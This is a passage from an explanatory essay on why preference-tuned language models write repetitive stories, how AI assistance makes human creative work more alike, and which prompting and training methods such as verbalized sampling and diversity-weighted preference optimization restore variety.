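| A railway platform | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| A shared washing machine | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

For γ = 2, the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, and 0.25/0.38 is about 0.66. This is like lowering the temperature, but for whole responses instead of one token at a time. At γ = 6.7, the washing machine appears in about one of every 500 stories, even though raters would think it as good as the lighthouse.

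These values of γ are illustrative. A γ of 2 means α and β are equal, and a γ of 6.7 comes from setting α to 0.57 and β to 0.1.

The figure of 0.57 comes from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated model responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues found 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt that had equal correctness scores, and calculated each response's average log-probability per token under two large base models. The difference in log-probability within a pair predicted which response raters found more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 for Llama 3.1 and 0.65 for GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

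A response that is one standard deviation more typical than its rival has roughly a 59% chance of winning, compared with 41% for one that is one standard deviation less typical. The estimated difference is 17 to 19 percentage points. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates fell slightly, to between 0.46 and 0.49.

In a further test on four more preference datasets, five smaller base models assigned the higher probability to the preferred response in about 54% to 62% of pairs. GPT-4 made the judgments in one of those datasets, so its results aren't evidence of human taste.

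### Why 0.57 isn't a measure of literary taste

The estimate of α shouldn't go straight into the formula for γ. Zhang and colleagues measured it with the average log-probability per token, but the derivation uses the probability of the whole response. If raters react to the average, the exponent for a response of *N* tokens is

1 + α/(β × N)

With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, this is 6.7 for a single token but only about 1.03 for a 200-token story.

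The effect can still matter, because whole stories differ so much in probability that even a small exponent can make a difference. In the matched pairs, one standard deviation of typicality under Llama multiplied a response's odds of winning by 1.42, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.35. Dividing that by a β of 0.1 gives 3.5, and e^3.5 is about 33, so fully effective training would multiply the odds of the more typical of two equally good responses by about 33. Actual training falls short of this, and it usually starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. A bias of this size could still narrow a model considerably, but the 6.7 figure is not a measurement.

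A bigger problem is that two responses matched on correctness can still differ in quality. One might ramble or contain a garbled sentence. The base model would give the garbled sentence a low probability, and raters would be right to prefer the other response. Some of the 0.57 therefore probably reflects good judgment rather than bias.

Correctness hardly applies to fiction. A dull lighthouse story and a brilliant one could both get full marks for it, so pairs matched on correctness can't show whether raters undervalue good stories that are unusual. HelpSteer's raters also scored coherence, and matching on that as well would be a stricter test. Researchers could also take pairs of stories that experienced readers consider equally good and see which ones ordinary raters choose. The result would depend on who judged the stories equally good, because experts and general readers have rather different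 ideas of quality.

### When most raters really do prefer it

Even if raters had no bias whatsoever, training could exaggerate what they want. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider two responses, one of which a share *p* of raters prefers. They prove that the ideal result of preference tuning gives that response a probability proportional to

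starting probability × p^(1/β)

and gives the other one a probability proportional to its own starting probability × (1 − p)^(1/β).

Suppose 60% of raters prefer the lighthouse story to the washing-machine story, and the starting model writes each equally often. In the reward model, the difference in reward between the two is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Training divides that difference by β. With β at 0.1, the result is 4.05, and e^4.05 is about 58. The tuned model therefore writes about 58 lighthouse stories for every washing-machine story, so lighthouse stories make up about 98% of its output.

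Developers commonly use a β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often the model would write the lighthouse story:

| Raters who prefer the lighthouse | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

General readers had only a weak preference, choosing one model's prompted prose in about 62% of quality comparisons. If a developer trained a model on choices like these with β at 0.1, the formula implies that the model would write in the favored style about 99% of the time, although none of those readers asked for that style nearly always.

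Slocum and colleagues give a small example of such narrowing. They trained a model with direct preference optimization, then asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. It kept naming the doctor Amelia. Raters presumably had no strong feelings about that name, but a very slight preference for it could be enough to cause the repetition.

Whether the amplification does harm depends on what the 60% means. If 60 people in every hundred want the lighthouse and the other 40 want something else, the 40 almost never get the story they would have chosen. If everyone picks the lighthouse 60% of the time because they barely care, they lose variety but not a favorite. If raters disagree only because some of them were careless, following the majority is an improvement, as Slocum and colleagues accept. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset they used, and much of that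 may be noise. Noise seems a less likely explanation when people disagree about which of two competent stories they enjoyed more.

The formula also predicts that a larger β will preserve variety, but Kirk and colleagues did not find this when they strengthened the penalty in their summarization experiments. The formula describes a pressure that training creates, and other parts of the process can outweigh that pressure.

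### Repetition without a preference

A model can also become repetitive when raters like two stories equally. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) analyze ordinary reinforcement learning, where a response's current probability affects how strongly training reinforces it. If *p* is a response's probability and its advantage is its reward minus the average reward, the logarithm of the ratio between two responses changes at the rate

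p(A) × advantage(A) − p(B) × advantage(B)

Suppose a model writes a good lighthouse story 50% of the time, an equally good washing-machine story 30% of the time, and gibberish the other 20%. Good stories earn a reward of 1 and gibberish earns 0, so the average reward is 0.8 and each good story has an advantage of 0.2. Weighted by frequency, the training push is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 toward the lighthouse story and only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 toward the washing-machine story. The lighthouse story's lead grows because it was already more common.

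The lead grows more slowly as the gibberish disappears. If every response earned the same reward, this formula would favor neither story. The example also leaves out the penalty for drifting, which pulls the model back toward its original mix. Sinha and colleagues demonstrated the problem on grid worlds, hypothesis puzzles and molecules, so its importance for fiction is uncertain. Still, when a tuned model keeps writing about lighthouses, we can't infer that people are especially fond of them.

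### Taste or error

People sometimes have good reason to prefer typical writing. Mourners hear a eulogy only once, so a speech they can follow is better for them. The preference looks more like an error if a reader praises a competition story as deep because it was easy to read, and would take back the praise on realizing this.

The earlier test of whether a taste survives learning where it came from could tell these cases apart, and research on moods suggests how to run it. People in a good mood report being more satisfied with their lives, but the effect weakens once someone points out what caused the mood. A similar reminder might weaken other judgments that rest on a misread feeling, as Chen and colleagues suggest for liking AI art. Researchers could tell half the raters that people often give stories higher marks merely because they are easy to read. If those raters still rated the typical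 story higher, that would be some evidence of real taste. The test isn't perfect, because the reminder might also lead some raters to mark down clear writing to seem discerning.

Paired comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one story to another. Imagine that 60 raters like the lighthouse story slightly more, by 1 point each, and 40 like the washing-machine story much more, by 4 points each. The lighthouse story wins the vote by 60 to 40, although the washing-machine story gives people more enjoyment in total (160 extra points against 60). A model trained on these votes would then write stories like the lighthouse one nearly every time, even though only 60% of raters preferred it. Recording the strength of preferences wouldn't always help novelty, because a few people may mildly enjoy an experiment that most people hate.

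Many developers also use models as raters, and training might have biased these models toward predictable writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tested this in two families of small models. After post-training, the models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token in one family and about 24% to 25% less in the other, as measured by a model from outside the family. But when the trained models judged which of two stories was better, they favored predictable stories barely more than before. The results rule out a shift of more than about five percentage points, even for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

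When asked which text was "more creative", the trained versions of these judges could no longer reliably tell a story from a copy with its words shuffled, and one chose the shuffled version 87% of the time. A developer who worries that human raters favor the familiar therefore can't solve that problem by having a small model reward creativity.

It would be better to change when and how people rate the stories. Besides the delayed ratings suggested earlier, readers could say how much they would mind losing each story, and some could first read ten others by the same model. If the lighthouse story stayed ahead in all these tests, the developer would have good reason to think people want it. If it fell behind only among those who had read the ten others, quick ratings by newcomers would be a poor guide to what regular users want, but still a sound one for someone who asks for one story a year.

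## Does AI assistance make creative work more alike?

A model that repeats itself doesn't necessarily make people's work more alike. Someone who asks for a story and gets one about Elias, a lighthouse and a nebula can keep the nebula and drop the lighthouse, or discard the whole story. To measure the effect of AI assistance, researchers have to compare the work people finish with a model's help to the work they finish without it.

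Experiments can show that AI assistance makes work more alike, but they usually use short tasks and pay participants a few dollars. Records of published writing cover real work, but other things changed in the same years, which makes the effect of AI hard to isolate. Claims about culture over decades go beyond both kinds of evidence.

### Stories from borrowed ideas

Much of this research builds on an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which access to GPT-4's ideas improved people's short stories but made them more alike. The researchers randomly assigned 293 writers to work alone, with access to one three-sentence idea, or with access to up to five. Of the writers with access, 88% requested at least one idea. Another 600 people then rated six stories each.

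| Change compared with unaided writers | One idea available | Up to five ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness (suits its readers and could become a published book) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, as a share of the range among unaided stories | +10.7% | +8.9% |

Access to one idea raised the stories' average similarity score by 0.87 points on a scale that runs to 100. The last row expresses that increase as a share of the 8.10 points separating the most unusual unaided story from the most typical, which gives 10.7%. The percentage doesn't mean that stories became about 10% more alike, and nobody reading two of them would notice the increase. That 8.10-point span depends on the two most extreme stories, so with more writers it would probably be wider and the percentage smaller. The increase is unlikely to be chance, since it was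 statistically significant both with one idea and with up to five.

The benefits went mostly to the less creative writers. Before the task, everyone named ten words as different in meaning as possible, a quick test of creativity. With up to five AI ideas available, low scorers' stories were 10.7% more novel and 11.5% more useful, which brought them level with the high scorers' stories. The high scorers gained almost nothing. Writers didn't seem to notice the difference, since they rated their own stories about the same in all three groups.

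Stories by writers with access to the model's ideas were also about 5% more similar to those ideas than unaided stories were to random ideas on the same topic. Writers apparently anchored on the ideas they saw, and having more to choose from hardly changed that. But they weren't rewarded for standing out, and they couldn't tell the model what they wanted.

### An average over 19 studies

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combines 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of *d* = 0.334, meaning AI-assisted work was more alike by about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random AI-assisted piece would score higher than a random unaided piece about 59% of the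 time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

In *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, Dolan (2026) reports that the effect was largest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transportation, and smaller for open-ended exercises, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip. The analysis found no strong evidence of differences among those exercises, writing and visual art, and it had too little data on music. The average is therefore only a rough guide to fiction.

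The choice of model probably matters too. The Stanford Daily's *The great smoothing* (2026) describes an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote essays alone, with the base model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version tuned on human feedback. Only InstructGPT made the essays more alike. We would expect this if post-training narrows a model's suggestions and people adopt them, though both models are now very old.

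A few of the 19 studies gave people a new creative task after they finished working with a model, and some of the similarity carried over. De Rooij and Biskjaer say only that the effect "may persist", and they consider this evidence preliminary because it comes from so few studies. The carry-over could be anchoring, in which people stay close to ideas they have recently seen. It doesn't show that people who use a model for a year come to think alike.

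### Drift toward American writing

If AI assistance pulls people's writing toward a common style, it will change some people's writing more than others'. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English. Three were about their favorite food, celebrity and festival, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants wrote without AI, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4o whenever they paused for a tenth of a second and could accept them by pressing a key.

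The suggestions saved time for both Indian and American participants, but more for the Americans. They also made the Indians write more like Americans, in both subject and style. For example, Indians who used the suggestions described their own food and festivals more as a Western outsider might. In a cartoon in the paper, a writer means to name the Bollywood star Shah Rukh Khan, gets the suggestion "Sylvester Stallone", and decides that Stallone is great too.

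This result complicates the case for giving audiences what they expect. An essay about Diwali that explains the lamps and sweets to newcomers may suit a reader in Ohio but would sound odd to the writer's cousins. A model that guesses the wrong audience can make a text more conventional and still fail to meet its readers' expectations.

The experiment was small, with 24 to 36 people in each of its four groups, and it used topics where cultural drift would be easy to see. The writers also couldn't tell the autocomplete what they wanted. In a chat, someone could ask for a text "for my family in Pune", but the experiment doesn't show how much of the drift would remain if they did.

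### When originality pays

In real life, people often have reasons to stand out. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) ran two randomized trials to test whether such reasons change AI's effect on how alike people's work is. In the first, 200 people wrote a short story of 250 to 350 words. In the second, 400 people wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Half of each group worked alone, and half could chat freely with GPT-5 mini.

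The trials also varied the reward. Some participants read that they were competing to stand out and that only the most original entries would earn bonuses. Others could earn a bonus by meeting a fixed standard of technical quality, however many people met it.

When people wrote camera pitches with AI, rewarding originality made the pitches significantly more varied on six of seven embedding measures. The stories mostly differed in the same direction, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, perhaps because each group had only 50 people. Even with the originality reward, AI-assisted writing didn't become as varied as unaided writing. Across both trials and both rewards, AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike than unaided texts in 19 of 28 comparisons.

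Incentives therefore reduced the similarity but didn't eliminate it. The trials can't show which part of the incentive worked, because the originality group had a different goal, a different kind of bonus and rivals to beat. If the instruction to stand out caused most of the effect, a teacher or an editor could get much of the benefit without paying a bonus.

How people used the model explains some of the result. Nearly everyone asked for at least one complete draft (91% of the story writers and 83% of the pitch writers), and many of the story drafts began with "I woke up in". Most people edited the drafts, and by the embedding measures, the first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the submitted texts. In the stories, editing removed nearly all of the extra overlap in wording, but the edited stories were still more alike by the embedding measures than unaided ones,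 so people seem to have changed the wording more than the underlying content.

In the pitch trial, about 67% of the three-word sequences in the median pitch came from the model when participants were rewarded for originality, compared with 87% when they were rewarded for quality. Story writers who kept little of the model's text produced stories about as varied as those of people who wrote alone. But they chose how much to keep, so they may have been the people who already had an idea. People with more experience of AI tended to keep more, which suggests that practice alone won't restore the variety.

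A model judge, GPT-6 Luna, scored pitches by people rewarded for originality somewhat lower on technical quality. Lower quality doesn't explain the added variety, though, because among pitches with the same score, those written for originality still varied more.

### Published stories, abstracts and essays

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of writing outside the laboratory, with more than 880,000 texts used across several tests. One test followed three kinds of writing from 2018 onward. Each month the researchers measured how much the texts differed in writing complexity, and they used a detector to estimate what share a model had written.

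| Source | Texts | Variety before ChatGPT | Variety after ChatGPT | Did AI use predict the changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories on Reddit | 318,490 | No clear trend | Declined | Yes |
| Computer science abstracts | 80,238 | Already declining | Declined faster | Yes |
| Local news on Patch | 379,583 | Rising slightly | Dropped at once, then declined | No |

Three declines after the same date are hard to dismiss as chance, but the table doesn't establish that AI caused them. The abstracts were already becoming more uniform. The news data stop in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. The test that links AI use to variety on Reddit looks back 20 months, so it must estimate about 40 quantities from about 60 usable months, and results from so little data can be fragile. Even a solid result from this test would show only that AI use came before the decline.

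The measure also covers stylistic complexity. If Reddit stories about lighthouses and washing machines all had equally complex sentences, the measure would register no variety among them.

According to the paper's summary, variance in complexity fell by 21% to 50% in a controlled test in which GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrote texts from before ChatGPT. When Llama 3 rephrased 1,000 Reddit stories, the variance fell by about half, from 0.0091 to 0.0045. When it corrected the grammar of 1,000 abstracts, their variance rose slightly, though not significantly. These figures don't describe published writing. No writer accepted or rejected any of the changes, so the test shows what happens when people give a model a finished text and accept whatever it returns.

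The rewrites mostly kept the meaning but removed some clues about who wrote the text. Computer programs that guess a writer's age, politics or personality from text became about six percentage points less accurate. Their wrong guesses tended toward authors who were older, male and Democratic. Like the drift toward American writing, this suggests that models move people toward a particular kind of writer rather than the population average.

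College applicants have a lot to gain from an essay that stands out. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared 372,793 applicants' personal statements from before and after ChatGPT's release. The words became more varied, but the ideas became more alike, both from one sentence to the next and from one essay to another. Three controlled experiments produced the same pattern, which makes AI a much more likely cause than the timing alone would suggest.

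Jo and Raghavan suggested that competition for places might partly counteract the effect of AI on admissions essays. Without that competition, the essays might have converged further. But raters considered the later essays more creative, even when they looked at many together, because of their richer vocabulary. An incentive to be original can't do much if the people judging the work don't notice when ideas repeat.

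Jo and Raghavan also cite *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026) as evidence that the surface features of admissions essays have converged. This could be true even if the essays use more varied words, because each applicant can use a wider vocabulary than before while drawing on the same words as other applicants.

### Wording and ideas

Wording is easier to separate from ideas in computer code than in prose. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs from 2019 to mid-2026 that people posted for 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where entrants compete to solve the same data problem.

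One part of the study concerns the "seed", an arbitrary number that lets a program repeat its random steps exactly. Programmers have long liked to use 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT appeared to 91.9% by May 2026. Like the name Elias, the seed is a choice that most people don't care about and so leave to the model.

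The wording of the programs also became more alike overall, but Burtch found no significant change in the variety of approaches. The programs converged most in routine matters such as variable names and data-loading steps. They didn't converge in their use of machine-learning algorithms, where the important decisions lie. The result was similar among people who had competed before ChatGPT, so an influx of beginners doesn't explain it.

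It seems safe to say that the programs' wording converged more than their approaches did, but approaches may have converged too. The average distance between programs' wording shrank by 0.0017 a month relative to its earlier trend. For approaches, the 95% confidence interval for the monthly change runs from −0.0021 to +0.0006, so a decline of the same size is possible. A second measure, which counts how many independent ways the programs in a contest differ, shows a clearer contrast between wording and approach. However, contests with more AI-written code had slightly more similar approaches. For each ten-percentage-point rise in the share of AI-written code, the distance between approaches fell by 0.009, about half the fall for wording.

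Burtch explains the difference by what people specify and what they delegate. A programmer who tells the model which algorithm to use but doesn't mention the seed will get that algorithm with a default seed. This explanation also fits stories well. Writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment delegated the opening idea, and their stories became more alike in content. The woman who brings her own notes about her grandmother's fish stall has already chosen the subject, so the model is more likely to standardize her sentences.

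It might also explain the admissions essays, if many applicants asked a model what to write about as well as how to phrase it, but Moon and colleagues would need the applicants' prompts to show that. Code also differs from fiction in that a program has to work, Kaggle's rankings reward solutions that beat everyone else's, and a story's phrasing is often part of its idea.

The evidence on visual art also seems mixed. Burtch summarizes work by Zhou, Lee and Gu on a large digital art platform, where generative AI reduced the variety of artists' work in some respects and increased it in others.

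### Culture over decades

ChatGPT has been public for only four years, so nobody has observed its effect on a generation of writers. A common worry is the feedback loop mentioned earlier, in which new models learn from writing that older models influenced. Morteza Dehghani, who worked on the study of Reddit, abstracts and local news, warns in an article by the University of Southern California's Dornsife college that "the cycle reinforces itself".

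Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) discusses an experiment in which AI systems, without retraining or human involvement, repeatedly described and regenerated their own images until they arrived at bland stock pictures. The article acknowledges that hardly anyone uses a model that way. The experiment shows where the systems drift when left alone, but a person who dislikes a picture can stop and ask for something else.

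Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, put people back into the loop with a mathematical model. Each writer has a preferred style but also feels some pressure to write like the AI. In the simplest version, each writer eventually settles at

style = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × the AI's style

where λ is the strength of the pressure, from 0 to 1. Suppose one writer likes 20% of her sentences to be fragments, another likes 60%, and the AI uses 30%. With λ at 0.5, the writers end up at 25% and 45%, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 20. With λ at 1, both end up at 30%.

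If developers keep retraining the AI on what these two people write, the AI moves to 40% and the writers to 30% and 50%, so the gap is still 20 points. Retraining has changed the common style without making the writers any more alike. In this model, the pressure to conform reduces variety, and retraining doesn't reduce it further as long as everyone feels the same pressure. If each writer has a personalized AI that learns partly from her own text, more of the difference between them can remain.

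Two assumptions may make this result too hopeful. The first is that retraining averages what people write, so it can't lose rare styles, whereas real training may. The second is that writers' preferences never change, so the woman who likes fragments goes on liking them however much AI text she reads. If children acquire their taste in sentences partly from models, preferences will converge, and the (1 − λ) term will preserve less and less variety.

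People may also resist sounding like AI. *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026) reports that the frequency of "delve" in major scholarly databases rose by more than 1,500% between 2022 and 2024. Its use declined after researchers and online communities identified it as a sign of AI writing, while "significant", a less notorious word that ChatGPT also uses often, kept spreading.

Mezeklieva tested whether people can keep making their writing distinct from AI's. Participants edited a news article to make it read as more human than a simulated AI's version. Each edited article went to the next participant in a chain, and the simulated AI adopted the earlier participants' tricks. In every chain, people kept finding new changes until the experiment ended, but the articles' vocabulary became steadily less varied. Participants set their writing apart from the machine's by making it simpler,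 and because they worked alone, they couldn't develop slang or a shared joke as a real community might.

Ghafouri (2025) argues more optimistically in *A Theory of Information, Variation* that the loss of variety is only the first stage and that new combinations of ideas will follow. There is a loose precedent, since writers have often reacted against a dominant style. But the prediction is untested for AI, and the theory gives no reason to expect a recovery in the lifetime of today's writers.

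Writers can react only against what they notice. "Delve" was easy to notice because it is a single, searchable word. A shared plot is much harder to see, especially when each version is worded differently. The people who rated the admissions essays found them more creative even as the ideas in them converged. If cultures do resist the influence of models, they will probably reject the words that models overuse long before they reject the stories.

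## Can models be trained or prompted to balance the two?

Researchers have made models' stories more varied through both prompting and training. Anyone can change a prompt with almost no effort. Changing how a model is trained takes far more, but it also affects the stories of people who just type "write a story" and accept the result. Most of this research does not address the separate problem of how much variety a particular request needs.

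### Asking for probabilities

Zhang and colleagues, whose account of typicality bias appeared earlier, propose a prompting method they call **verbalized sampling**:

1. Instead of one story, ask the model for five, each with a number for how probable it is.
2. Optionally, ask only for unlikely ones, for example stories with a probability below 0.10.
3. Draw one of the five, either at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities. (Someone who would rather choose can read all five.)

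In one example, a story had to begin "Without a goodbye". Given the plain request, the model kept writing about Elara, who has vanished and left her side of the bed cold, and her partner Liam. With verbalized sampling, it wrote separate stories about an email from an old friend moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables.

The proposed explanation is that post-training pushes a model toward the most typical answer to any request. The most typical answer to "tell me a joke about coffee" is a stock joke, but the most typical answer to a request for several jokes with probabilities is a spread of jokes, which may resemble what the model learned in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the names of US states. A plain request for a state mostly produced California and Texas, while Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities, averaged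 over ten trials, came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of pretraining text.

States are an easy case because there are only fifty. It seems unlikely that a model can work out its real probability of writing a particular 500-word story, so the 0.08 beside a story is probably a rough label for "unusual". The label still has some effect, since diversity rose as the researchers lowered the threshold in step 2.

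### What the prompt achieved

By an embedding measure, verbalized sampling made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as plain requests did. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | Ask for one | Ask for five | Ask for five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

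Zhang and colleagues report a 25.7% improvement in human ratings of diversity, not quality. That figure fits the poems, but the gain was about 12% for stories and 64% for jokes. Nearly all of the gain for jokes came from asking for five at once, so the probabilities added little.

In the embedding test, an average over all pairs of responses mostly reflects differences between separate requests. The test used 30 responses per prompt, written in six batches of five, so only 60 of the 435 possible pairs come from the same batch. This matters because the model can see the earlier responses in a batch as it writes the later ones. If the responses differed only for that reason, the variety would not help a thousand users who each receive one story.

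As judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the standard version of the method lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. Two other versions, in which the model reasons first or produces its batches over several turns, raised quality in the larger models. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. The best of them, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old, so today's models may benefit more, but that needs testing.

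The claim that verbalized sampling recovers 66.8% of a base model's diversity comes from testing one model, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, on writing poems. The base model scored 45.4% on the embedding measure. With plain requests, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning. With verbalized sampling, it stayed around 30%.

### Temperature and "write something different"

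Raising the temperature, a more familiar remedy, has a much smaller effect. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that raising GPT-4o's from 0 to 1 lowered the average similarity of its ideas only from 0.382 to 0.321, and that going from 0 to 0.5 made no significant difference.

Thennal D K and Hatzel tried temperatures from 0.2 to 1 on versions of the small Olmo model from three stages of training. Raising the temperature barely changed the versions after preference tuning, but it had a larger effect on the version with only supervised fine-tuning. When the reference story and one of the two candidate stories both came from that version, the automatic judge picked that candidate as the closer one 99.2% of the time at the lowest temperature and 76.9% at the highest. A preference-tuned model may be so confident about each next word that flattening the odds a little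 rarely changes its choice.

Raising a model's temperature flattens the probabilities of possible next words, and flattening them a lot ruins the text. When Slocum and colleagues set the temperature to 1.4, one of their doctor stories broke down into non-words and scraps of computer code. Temperature also seems to have little effect on the larger choices in a story. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, higher temperatures slightly increased the variety of names, styles and tones but left the variety of genres about the same.

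Thennal D K and Hatzel also tested negative prompting, which means telling a model what to avoid. The models in each group took turns writing stories. Each model saw all the earlier stories, including those by the other models, and was told to write something as different as possible. Each model repeated itself less, but the models' stories still resembled one another much more than they resembled stories written by people.

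This result is compatible with the gains from verbalized sampling, which Thennal D K and Hatzel didn't try. Zhang and colleagues also found that repeatedly asking for "another" worked less well than asking for probabilities. The two groups set different standards. A method can double the distance between a model's stories and still leave each one closer to other models' stories than to anything a person wrote. Verbalized sampling might well fail that harder test too.

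### Keeping count of the names

Verbalized sampling has no memory, so it can't notice that the model has named a keeper Elias in 400 other people's stories this morning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* adds a memory, for names only. The model writes a story with placeholders where the names belong, then proposes five sets of names with probabilities. A program weights each set, fills in the placeholders, and updates its count:

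weight = stated probability × e^(−λ × overuse)

A name's overuse is its share of the characters in the model's ordinary stories or in the current run, whichever is larger, and a set's overuse is the total for its names. The setting λ controls how heavily overuse counts. Suppose a story has one character, and the model gives the name Elias a probability of 0.7 and Oswin 0.3. If 20% of characters are already called Elias, none are called Oswin, and λ is 10, the weights are about 0.095 for Elias and 0.3 for Oswin, so the character is named Oswin 76% of the time.

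Across 20 models, the chance that two characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. The placeholders and probabilities alone cut repetition by 89%, and adding the counter brought the reduction to 95%. The share of names that appear in civil registers stayed close to normal, whereas lists of forbidden names more than halved that share because the models began inventing names.

This is impressive for a method that needs no retraining, but a program can easily replace Elias with Oswin in a finished story, and the story will still be about a lighthouse. Counting plots would require a reliable way to tell when two match. A company could keep such a count across its users, but a single user couldn't.

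### Giving unusual winners more weight

Preference tuning on chosen and rejected responses normally treats every pair alike. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, give a pair more weight when the winning response is unlike the other responses to the same prompt. For direct preference optimization, the quantity that training tries to reduce becomes

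loss = −w × log(1 / (1 + e^(−m)))

m = β × (log of the winner's growth − log of the loser's growth)

"Growth" is a response's current probability divided by its probability in the starting model. Ordinary training sets *w* to 1 for every pair.

Suppose a prompt has four stories. Two are about lighthouses and are only 0.1 apart in embedding distance. A story set on a railway platform is 0.4 from each of them, and a story about a washing machine is 0.7 from each of the other three. Each story's weight starts as its average distance from the others. These averages are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, then multiplied by a constant so that they add up to four, the number of stories.

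| Story | Average distance | Rescaled | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lighthouse 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Railway platform | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Washing machine | 0.7 | 1 | 3 |

Now suppose readers preferred the washing-machine story to Lighthouse 1. At the start of training, neither story's probability has changed, so *m* is 0 and the unweighted loss is 0.69. The weight triples the loss to 2.08, and the pair pushes the model three times as hard as it would without the weight. If the washing-machine story's probability later doubles and the lighthouse story's halves, *m* rises to about 0.14 with β at 0.1, and the weighted loss falls to 1.88.

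If the lighthouse story had won, its weight of 0 would have removed the pair from training. The washing-machine story would have gained nothing, because only winners are weighted. The method therefore amplifies unusual stories only when readers already preferred them.

Chung and colleagues trained two small models on stories from a Reddit writing forum, using upvotes to determine which stories were better. They measured how much stories differed in both meaning and style. Their best model, with 8 billion parameters, came close to the diversity of the human stories and scored only slightly below the best commercial model they tested on quality. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports a 23% gain in diversity with a 5% loss of quality.

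Five of the researchers also compared sets of four story summaries without knowing which model had produced them:

| Opponent | Question | New method chosen | Opponent chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Which set has the best story? | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | Which set is more diverse? | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary preference tuning | Which set has the best story? | 50% | 34% |
| Ordinary preference tuning | Which set is more diverse? | 62% | 26% |

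The wins over GPT-4o are less informative than they look, because training on thousands of Reddit writers had already made the ordinary version more varied than GPT-4o. The lead over the ordinary version was statistically significant for diversity but not for quality, and the judges hardly agreed about which sets were more diverse (agreement was 0.12, where 0 is chance). Asking which set has the best story also favors a varied model, since four different stories are more likely to include an excellent one.

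The examples also suggest a drawback that the scores may not reflect. One prompt was a line of dialogue in which someone asks a lover, now a king, why he is trembling. One of the new model's stories was about a child who goes diving and discovers a family tradition of hunting sea spirits. That is less predictable than a story about a nervous king, but the person who wrote the prompt might have wanted the king in the story.

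The method also needs enough stories per prompt. Quality fell when prompts had at most four, probably because too many pairs had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality but reduced diversity somewhat. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) adds terms for novelty and surprise to the weighting.

### Choosing rare but good examples

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, leave the loss unchanged but change which responses are paired. The model writes many responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. The usual method is to pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Lanchantin and colleagues instead pair the most unusual of the high-scoring responses with the most common of the low-scoring ones.

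Suppose a polished lighthouse story scores 10, the washing-machine story 8, a dull lighthouse story 4, and a page of surreal gibberish 2. Ordinary practice would teach the model to prefer the polished lighthouse story to the gibberish. If "near" means within 30% of the range of scores, the new pair instead teaches it to prefer the washing-machine story to the dull lighthouse story. This pair teaches the model to avoid a cliché, but no longer teaches it to avoid gibberish. In one experiment, the researchers added pairs of valid and invalid responses to protect quality.

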